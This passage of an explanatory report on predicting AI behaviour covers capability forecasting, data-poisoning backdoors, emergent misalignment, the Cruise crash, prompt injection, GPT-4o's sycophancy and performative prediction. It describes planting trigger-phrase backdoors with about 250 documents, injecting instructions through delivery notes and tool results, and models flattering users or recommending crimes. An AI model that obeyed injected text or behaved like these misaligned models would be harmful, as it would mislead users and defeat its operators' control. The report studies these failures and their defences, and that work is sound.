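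Forecasters can do better still if they know which part of the network an ability depends on. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. A component that retrieves information from the previous token formed first, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models would learn to continue repeated patterns. It typically formed about 15 per cent of the training run before the ability appeared. Howe then built an artificial language in which the same component was useful for something else. Forecasts based on that component alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, while a rule that took more of the mechanism into account gave no false alarms.

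In all of this work, someone had named the ability beforehand and written a test for it. Ganguli and colleagues observe that a whole area of competence can stay unknown until someone happens to supply an input that requires it. The forecasts also concern what a model will be able to do, not how often a finished model will misbehave, which is a separate problem.

### A few hundred documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) suggests that a small number of bad documents can affect a model even among billions of good ones. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, designed to make the model produce gibberish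 whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. The 250 documents made up just 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly protected the model.

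The proportion of bad material in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to what the model may have learned from it. Ordinary testing also does little to help, because the model behaves normally unless a tester happens to type the trigger.

The experiment tested simple behaviours, and its largest model was small by current standards. In a related test with a different behaviour, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not check whether their backdoors would survive the post-training that developers give a model before release, and they say that earlier research on this is inconclusive. So they have shown that a few documents can implant a behaviour, but not that anyone could get one into a finished commercial product this way.

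### Narrow training with broad effects

Souly and colleagues knew what behaviour they were putting in, but training can also change behaviour unrelated to its content. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

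Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. However, GPT-4o itself had generated all of the wrong advice at the researchers' request. When people had written the training data, broad misalignment appeared only if the model was already slightly misaligned before fine-tuning or had become slightly incoherent after it.

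Later replications found the effect to be real but sensitive to details. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to reverse the effect, but the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and the rapid reversal largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight models and 13 sets of training data in November, using 3,202 test items. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had changed, such as deception, flattery or discrimination, so a developer who looks only at a single score could miss these differences.

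One explanation is that the model learned many characters from its original training data, and that the narrow examples bring out a bad one. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked ten that strongly affected misalignment. The most powerful was active in text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models and matched them against a million web documents. They found many stories about villains and domination. This fits the explanation, but proving that the features came from those stories would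 require retraining the models without them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of personas makes emergent misalignment seem more mysterious than it is. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts was to its activity on the training examples. Answers to the closer prompts tended to become more harmful after fine-tuning, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half.

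Emergent misalignment was a surprise in 2025, but this evidence suggests that developers can now anticipate it if they measure the right thing beforehand. It is less clear why it happens. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, partly because the explanations rest on different models, data and training methods.

### Filters, records and a look inside

Filtering works best for material that a developer can recognise one document at a time. It should give some protection against emergent misalignment, since Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the share of wrong answers in the data. But some harmful training data look harmless, and no filter for dangerous content would remove them. Li and colleagues, for instance, also produced misalignment by training on examples of an assistant expressing unpopular tastes, such as a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. Filtering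 can also remove too much, since excluding every story with a villain would discard much of the world's fiction.

Deliberate poisoning is hard to filter out because it takes so few documents. Souly and colleagues also cite an attack that teaches a model how to respond to a prompt that never appears in the training data. But they see an advantage for the defender, because the attacker has to act first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

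Good records let a developer check whether a given text was in the corpus. OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data and found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally got into it, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. Outsiders could not have found this, because OpenAI published no details of how it had built the dataset. Vetter and colleagues could search for the villain stories only because they used an open corpus. Even a complete record of the training data, however, would not show what the model learned from it.

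Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, addresses that more directly. Wang and colleagues found the toxic-persona feature active in every misaligned model they examined, sometimes before misalignment appeared in the sampled answers. They propose using such features as an early warning. Nadaf blocked a small set of persona-related directions in a Qwen model's activity throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

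Other results make it doubtful that one warning sign will work in every case. Rao and colleagues found that internal changes that earlier researchers had linked to misalignment did not consistently track the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model worse.

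In all these studies, the researchers started with a behaviour they already knew about and searched inside the model for its cause. None of them started with the weights and listed everything the model had learned from training. A supplier can therefore tell the shop that it looked for a particular behaviour and didn't find it, but can't promise that there are no unknown ones. Customers will soon send messages unlike anything the supplier tried, and if the supplier trains later versions on their feedback, those messages will become part of the training data too.

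## Live data: unforeseen inputs, shifting use and learning from users

A supplier can at least search its training data and test the finished model before release, but live input arrives later, from people and sources the supplier doesn't control. This input may include situations that nobody anticipated, or text that a language model treats as an instruction. The mix of inputs may also change over time, sometimes because of the system's own actions.

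### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her. Its operator, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) pieces together a timeline from their reports.

The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman walked onto the crossing against the signal, passed in front of the taxi and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

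| Seconds from the taxi's impact | On the road | In the taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | The woman starts across the taxi's lane | Predicts she will be out of the way in time; the taxi keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | She has reached the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | A camera captures the moment |
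| −2.0 | She is still in contact with the Nissan | Loses track of her, apart from intermittent detections |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake |
| −0.25 | The taxi is travelling at 19.1 mph | Brakes and steers for an unidentified obstacle |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath | |
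| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again | Begins to pull over |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good | Has detected a slipping wheel, but not a trapped person |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, explains that the taxi's software selected a response to a collision based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In some cases the taxi stayed where it was, and in many others it pulled over out of traffic. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard.

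The software estimated the point of impact from its tracking of nearby objects in the moments before. By then the woman was so close that the taxi's body largely hid her from its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact and directed the taxi to pull over. According to Cruise, a map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

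The manoeuvre was safe only if nobody was under the car. It was meant to bring the taxi to a minimum-risk condition, but Koopman points out that the industry defines this condition only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which is not necessarily the least dangerous option.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Like the refund function's rejection of the late parcel, the crash shows that a program can do what its designers intended and still do harm if they left something out. Bloomfield and Rushby think that identifying what a design assumes about its environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the job. The crash also supports Nolte and colleagues' view that an open world causes trouble however engineers build the software. A learned component predicted the woman's path, but an engineer writing rules by hand could just as easily have programmed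 the car to pull off the road after a side impact.

Accounts differ on how far Cruise should have foreseen this. Quinn Emanuel recorded that staff used words such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such an event. Koopman accepts that the Nissan's driver started the incident, but argues that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to the vast majority of dangers that other people create. There were also warning signs: the woman had stopped in a lane of moving traffic, a car had hit her a few feet away, and that car had then braked hard. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

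Koopman thinks the software should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again, because it had recently lost track of a pedestrian who had probably been in a collision. This remedy doesn't require anyone to have imagined this particular accident. The remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi had started to pull over a twentieth of a second after stopping.

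Cruise found the fault only after the crash had hurt someone. It spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations, and estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 sets of driving software. If 950 taxis each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. Cruise then removed this known fault by updating the collision software so that a taxi in the same situation would stay still.

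### Text that acts as an instruction

The refund function reads only a date from the courier's tracking page. A wrong date may cause a wrong decision about that parcel, but nothing on the page can make the function do more than compare a number of days with 0 and 30.

The refund assistant reads the page as text, in the same context as the shop's instructions and the customer's message. If the page includes a delivery note in which the customer typed instructions for the assistant instead of the driver, the assistant may follow them as if the shop had written them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

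Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older weakness in conventional software, in which someone types a database command into a form and a carelessly written program passes it to the database to run. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's commands and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that, to the model, "there is only ever 'next token'".

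Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to prioritise the developers' own instructions. But the model has to learn to respect those markers, and learned behaviour can fail. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the NCSC thinks many defences merely impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that can't tell them apart.

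The shop also cannot tell the assistant to let nothing on the page affect its decision, because the delivery date is supposed to affect it. The assistant has to distinguish the date from a sentence claiming that the shop has already approved the refund by judging from the text what the words mean and who has the authority to say them.

Prompt injection also makes it harder to predict how often the assistant will fail. An insurer can estimate next year's fires from past ones as long as most fires are accidents, but the estimate is of little use if arsonists learn a new method. Likewise, a shop can test the assistant on a million ordinary messages and learn almost nothing about how it would handle a page written to mislead it. Even if the shop knew that 4 per cent of attempts succeed, it would still need to know how many attempts to expect. Ten a month would probably do no harm, while 10,000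 would produce about 400 wrong decisions. The number of attempts depends on how many people hear that the attack works, and they can also keep changing the wording until it does.

In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language-model applications should consider.

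Defences can still make attacks much less likely to succeed. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested 14 routes of attack on a system of six cooperating agents. Attacks hidden in tool results, which is how a tracking page would reach the refund assistant, succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts. Two-thirds of the agents could be made to exceed their role in at least one way, despite standing instructions not to.

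Nandy then added four defences outside the models:

- signed messages between agents, with a record of where each piece of text came from
- cleaning of text as it enters or leaves an agent
- access for each agent only to the tools its role requires
- a monitor for unusual patterns of communication.

Together these defences reduced the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. Cleaning the text cut successful attacks through tool results by 78 per cent, but about one attempt in eleven would still succeed. Restricting tools eliminated attacks in which one agent gains powers that belong to another. These figures come from a single test system and a fixed list of attacks, so an attacker who studied the defences might do better.

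Training a model on examples of attacks is another common defence, but more examples do not always help. In November, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks had become easier to hijack. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, may collect thousands of examples that are the same attack in different words. A supplier's claim that its model was trained on 10,000 attacks therefore does not show how many kinds of attack the training covered.

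According to ITPro, the NCSC considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The refund assistant is such a deputy because the shop has authorised it to pay out money, and someone without that authority may get it to pay. The agency advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, for example by limiting an agent's permissions.

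### New inputs and new answers

No one needs to attack the assistant for its results to get worse. The customers may change, or the correct response to them may. If *x* is a message and *y* is the right response to it, the chance of meeting the pair is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*).

Distribution shift in the narrow sense is a change in P(*x*), the mix of messages. A change in P(*y* | *x*) means the same message now calls for a different response. Many researchers call this concept drift, though some use "distribution shift" for both.

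Suppose the assistant mishandles 1 per cent of ordinary returns and 10 per cent of returned gifts, because the person writing to it about a gift isn't the one who paid. For most of the year, gifts make up 5 per cent of returns, and the overall error rate is 1.45 per cent. In January they make up 40 per cent, and the rate rises to 4.6 per cent even though the assistant hasn't changed. The shop could have forecast this increase if it had measured the two error rates separately, but not from the average alone.

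Suppose the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, but nobody updates the assistant's instructions. If 8 per cent of messages concern parcels sent back between day 31 and day 60, the assistant now wrongly refuses all of those returns, although refusing them was correct the week before. The messages may look the same as they did before the change.

The two changes therefore need different checks. The shop can detect a change in the mix of messages by counting them, without knowing the right response to any of them. It can detect a change in the right response only by finding out what that response now is, perhaps by having staff decide a sample of cases again. In this example the shop made the change itself and could have told the assistant. The assistant would get no such notice if a courier began to scan parcels a day late, or if customers started using a familiar phrase in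 a new sense.

### What Tay and GPT-4o took from their users

Developers may let a system learn from its users so that it keeps up with them. Microsoft planned to do this with Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, which it launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built filters, studied how diverse groups of users got on with its chatbot Tay, and stress-tested it under various conditions before releasing it. Microsoft also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot with some 40 million users in China. But a group of users coordinated a kind of attack that Microsoft had not prepared for. Neither the volunteers in its studies nor the users of XiaoIce had shown how strangers on Twitter would behave once they found they could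 make a company's chatbot say something outrageous.

The evidence that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned bad behaviour from its users is weaker than its frequent use as an example suggests. Many of the worst posts came from people asking Tay to repeat their words, and it is not publicly known whether repetition was a built-in feature or something Tay had learned. Other offensive posts did not depend on repetition. Microsoft referred only to "a vulnerability". It promised to bring Tay back once it could better anticipate malicious intent, but Tay returned only briefly, by accident, a week later. Microsoft also concluded that it could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public.

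In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic, even though users meant no harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies to the reward signals in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72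 to 0.68, and training makes replies like it more common.

OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

The update generally did well on standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that gave the new model to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure. The test therefore relied partly on the same signal that had helped cause the problem, and a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well on it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

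The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before general release. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

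A better filter for malicious users might have protected Tay, but it would not have helped with GPT-4o, whose users were honestly rating the replies they liked. OpenAI also said that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This change in use made the model's flattery a more serious fault, because flattery that is only irritating in an answer about spreadsheets can be dangerous in one about someone's mental health.

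The episode also matters to businesses that build on someone else's model. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. If a shop's model supplier made a similar change, the shop's refund assistant could start giving in to upset customers more often, even though the shop had changed nothing and had run its own tests the week before.

### Systems that change the data they learn from

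GPT-4o went through one round of this kind of learning before OpenAI withdrew it. If a developer retrains a system repeatedly, each version can influence the data that shape the next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later work, describe the opposite effect, where a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, sends drivers there and so fills it.

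Using a system can change its inputs as well as the right answers. A higher interest rate changes whether an applicant will repay. Applicants who know how the bank scores them may also adjust their forms to look more creditworthy, which changes the inputs without making them more likely to repay.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining then chooses

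θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(*z*; θ) over data *z* from D(θₜ).

The process has settled when retraining returns the model already in use. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and they proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. If the parameters move by one unit, the data points would have to move by at most ε on average to turn the old distribution into the new one. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and so how firmly a given set of data determines the best model. The number β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the process settles if εβ/γ is below 1.

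Suppose the refund assistant can offer a goodwill payment to customers with a complaint. Each month the shop retrains it to predict the average amount they ask for, θ pounds, and it then offers that amount. Word gets round, and customers next month ask for an average of 10 + εθ pounds. With the loss ½(*y* − θ)², where *y* is the amount a customer asks for, both γ and β equal 1, and the condition becomes ε < 1. Starting from an offer of nothing, successive months give:

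ε = 0.5: 0, 10, 15, 17.50, 18.75, … approaching 20

ε = 1.5: 0, 10, 25, 47.50, 81.25, … growing without limit

In the first line, customers add half of the current offer to their basic request of £10, so the gap to £20 halves every month. In the second, they add one and a half times the offer, so each correction to the model leads to a larger one the next month, until the shop imposes a cap or someone notices how much it is spending.

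Repeated retraining can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. A model retrained on these outcomes alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast would do the same if every driver followed it, because drivers would fill a road forecast to be clear and avoid one forecast to be jammed.

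This example has no stable prediction, because the outcome jumps at ½. Economists studied this problem much earlier. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Their result shows that such a forecast exists, but not that a shop would reach it by retraining every month.

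A stable model is not necessarily a good one, either. When the assistant predicts £20, customers ask for £20 on average, so new data will give the shop no reason to change the prediction. But without the offers they would have asked for £10. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a model encounters there never challenge it. They also point out that a model can reduce its errors either by learning what people do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. An accuracy score does not show which has happened.

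Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, every stable model lies close to the one with the lowest loss after release, and that the largest possible gap between them shrinks as ε does. But that loss measures prediction errors, so a shop that cares about its costs would have to include them in the loss.

The theorem doesn't directly cover language models, because it requires a loss with a single lowest point and a minimum curvature everywhere, and the loss of a large neural network doesn't meet those conditions. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that if any of the assumptions fails, retraining isn't guaranteed to settle. The basic theory also assumes that releasing the same model twice would produce the same data both times, but people who have found a weakness in a chatbot remember it, so the data may differ the second time.

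Later work has relaxed some of the requirements. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest settles in more cases, and often faster. This method would not stop the runaway in the goodwill example, where customers ask in every round for more than the assistant just offered.

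Still, the theory suggests that a designer can try to measure how strongly users' behaviour responds to a system before retraining the system on that behaviour. The shop could offer a small random group of customers a larger payment and see how much more they ask for next time. This would probably underestimate the response, because customers also learn from one another what to ask for, and they would have little to talk about in a small trial.

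## Predictability defined and measured

Nobody can list every message that customers will send the refund assistant. The shop may not need one if it can tell, when a message arrives, whether the assistant is likely to handle it correctly, because it can then pass the doubtful messages to staff. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, argue that developers should aim for systems whose successes and failures people can foresee in this way, and give a formula for how far a system falls short of that aim.

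### Scoring the best available forecast

The formula measures unpredictability, Q:

Q(*p*, E, F_b) = min over *p̂* in F_b of 𝔼[ S( *p̂*(V | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v* ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *i* is a single task, such as one customer's message, *s* is the system and *u* is the user.
- E is the "ecosystem", which specifies how often each combination of task, system and user occurs.
- V is validity. For the refund assistant it might be 1 if the customer gets the right amount and 0 otherwise. The value that V takes on one occasion is *v*.
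- *p* is the true probability of each value of V for a given combination, and *p̂* is a predictor's estimate of it.
- F_b is a family of predictors that cost no more than a budget *b* to train and run.
- S is a scoring rule, which gives a penalty for each forecast once the outcome is known.
- 𝔼 takes the average penalty over everything that might happen, and "min" picks the predictor with the lowest average.

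Unpredictability is therefore the average penalty of the best forecaster that someone has the resources to use. The scoring rule must be strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by stating the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If the forecast probability of success is 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 if the assistant succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

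Suppose the assistant handles each message correctly with a chance of 0.7, like a biased coin. The best forecast is 0.7 every time, and its expected Brier score is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

Any other forecast *q* has an expected score of 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)². The 0.21 comes from chance, so learning more about the coin can't reduce it. The (*q* − 0.7)² term comes from ignorance and shrinks as the forecaster learns more about the coin. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

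Suppose instead that the assistant is deterministic, always succeeding on 70 per cent of messages and always failing on the other 30 per cent. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart will again do best by forecasting 0.7 and score 0.21. This time the whole penalty comes from ignorance, because a forecaster who could recognise the difficult messages would score zero. Zhou and colleagues note that the unpredictability of any deterministic system could approach zero with enough data, time and computing power, but finding a perfect predictor is intractable in practice. Making a language model's arithmetic repeatable therefore lowers the minimum penalty achievable in principle, but doesn't by itself improve anyone's forecasts.

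### Six cars with the same average

Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems, A to F, each with an average validity of 62.5 per cent. If every journey either succeeds or fails, a forecaster who knows only this average will give each journey a 0.625 probability of success and get an expected Brier score of 0.234, whichever system is driving.

The systems fail under different conditions. A's results depend mainly on how winding the road is, and B's on how foggy it is. For C and D, both conditions matter. No simple formula based on these two conditions predicts the results of E or F. If a formula can use only one input, A is easy to predict but C is difficult. With two inputs, C becomes predictable as well, but E and F remain difficult.

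A passenger with system A can look at a map and decide whether to go, while one with system E has to accept that three journeys in eight will go wrong without warning. However, E is unpredictable only relative to this family of predictors. A predictor that also had information about traffic, for example, might find a pattern, though there might not be one.

Zhou and colleagues describe a study that measured the same effect in real systems. The systems were software agents competing in the Animal-AI Olympics, where they navigated a simulated environment to reach a reward. Forecasts based on the average success rate of all the agents had a Brier score of 0.248, barely better than always forecasting a 50% chance of success. Using each agent's own average instead lowered the score to 0.176. Adding the reward's size, its distance and one coordinate of its position lowered it to 0.154, and using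 every recorded feature of the task lowered it only slightly further, to 0.148.

### The validity envelope

Zhou and colleagues define a system's validity envelope as the largest part of its ecosystem in which the expected validity is at least ω and the predictor's expected penalty is at most σ. The envelope depends on evidence of where the system works and how well someone can predict whether it will work, whereas a developer chooses an operational design domain when designing the system.

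The refund assistant, for example, makes errors on 1 per cent of ordinary returns and 10 per cent of returned gifts. A predictor whose only information is whether a return is a gift will forecast 0.99 for ordinary returns and 0.9 for gifts, with expected Brier scores of 0.0099 and 0.09. If the shop sets ω at 0.99 and σ at 0.01, ordinary returns fall inside the envelope, but including any gifts would bring the expected validity below 0.99. The shop therefore has its staff handle returned gifts. The staff have far more work during the January rush of gifts, but the assistant's error rate on the returns it still handles stays at 1 per cent. This works only while both error rates hold, so the shop would have to measure them again after any update to the model.

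A system that always fails is perfectly predictable. A constant forecast of failure is always right, so Q is zero. Zhou and colleagues accept this objection to prizing predictability, which is why the envelope also sets a minimum for validity. A useless system therefore has no envelope. When a system fails at only part of its work, predictable failure is still better than unpredictable failure. If the assistant got every order with two currencies wrong, the shop could keep those orders away from it.

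Simplifying a system doesn't necessarily make its failures easier to predict. A program that sends every complaint to the same department behaves completely predictably. But to predict which complaints it will misdirect, someone has to work out where each one belongs, which is the job the program was supposed to do.

An envelope excludes some tasks that the system would have done correctly. In an experiment on four GPT-3 models that converted untidy data into a standard format, researchers trained a small separate program to predict which tasks the models would get right. They rejected any task with a predicted chance of success below 1 per cent. This avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining tasks rose from 55.2 to 69.2 per cent, still far too low for paying out money. A higher threshold would exclude more failures and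 more correct answers.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a developer might prefer the less accurate of two systems if it is more predictable. In the Animal-AI Olympics, an entrant called Sparklemotion succeeded more often than one called Juohmaru but was much harder to predict. Whether Juohmaru would be the better choice depends on how much harm an unexpected failure does and whether anyone else can take over the tasks Juohmaru would fail.

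### Predicting a more capable system

The forecasts so far concern whether a result will be acceptable. Predicting a system's actual decisions is harder. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that this is impossible for a sufficiently intelligent system, even for someone who knows its goals. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

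Yampolskiy's argument has a gap, because someone could predict a system's decisions without being as smart as the system. A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, asks whether a person could work through the calculations of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, on paper. That person would predict every move without getting any better at chess, although a single move would take more than a lifetime. The argument therefore needs a limit on the forecaster's time and tools, which is the budget *b* in Zhou and colleagues' formula. With a realistic budget, Yampolskiy's conclusion is very plausible. A similar problem can arise without superintelligence, since the refund assistant's designer already can't predict its exact words.

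But his conclusion covers only part of what a forecaster might want to know. The subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* refers to "All Actions of a Smarter Agent", and someone who cannot predict all of an agent's actions may still predict some of them, or their result. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance. He also gives the standard example of Deep Blue, whose developers did not know which move it would choose on each turn but could predict that it would try to win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, argues more generally that as a program becomes more intelligent, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of where those actions will lead. In terms of the formula, Q is high if V is "the next move is the one I expected" and low if V is "the computer wins".

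This reply is reassuring about safety only if certain conditions that hold in chess also hold for the system in question. Someone must know what the system is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the aim of winning, whereas the developers of a learned system have to infer its aims from its training and behaviour. There must also be good evidence that the system can achieve that aim in the situation at hand. In chess, many earlier games can provide this evidence because the board and the rules stay the same.

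People must also share the system's aim if predicting its success is to help them. Kasparov could have predicted that a strong enough computer would beat him, but the prediction would not have helped him.

Finally, the predicted outcome has to include everything people care about. A chess player doesn't mind how many pawns the computer sacrifices on the way to a win. Yampolskiy warns that outside chess, most ways to reach a desirable result are unsafe or have harmful side effects. If the shop predicts only that customers will leave the conversation satisfied, it may be right because the assistant has been paying refunds it shouldn't.

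Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that AI can never be 100 per cent safe, because it may be possible to rule out a particular harm without predicting the system's decisions. In an example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice playing against a powerful chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Similarly, if the payment software can send money only to the card that paid for the order, the shop can rule out payments to strangers without predicting what the assistant will write. The shop can't use this approach to rule out harms from actions the assistant is allowed to take, such as refusing a refund that a customer is owed.

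### How well people predict

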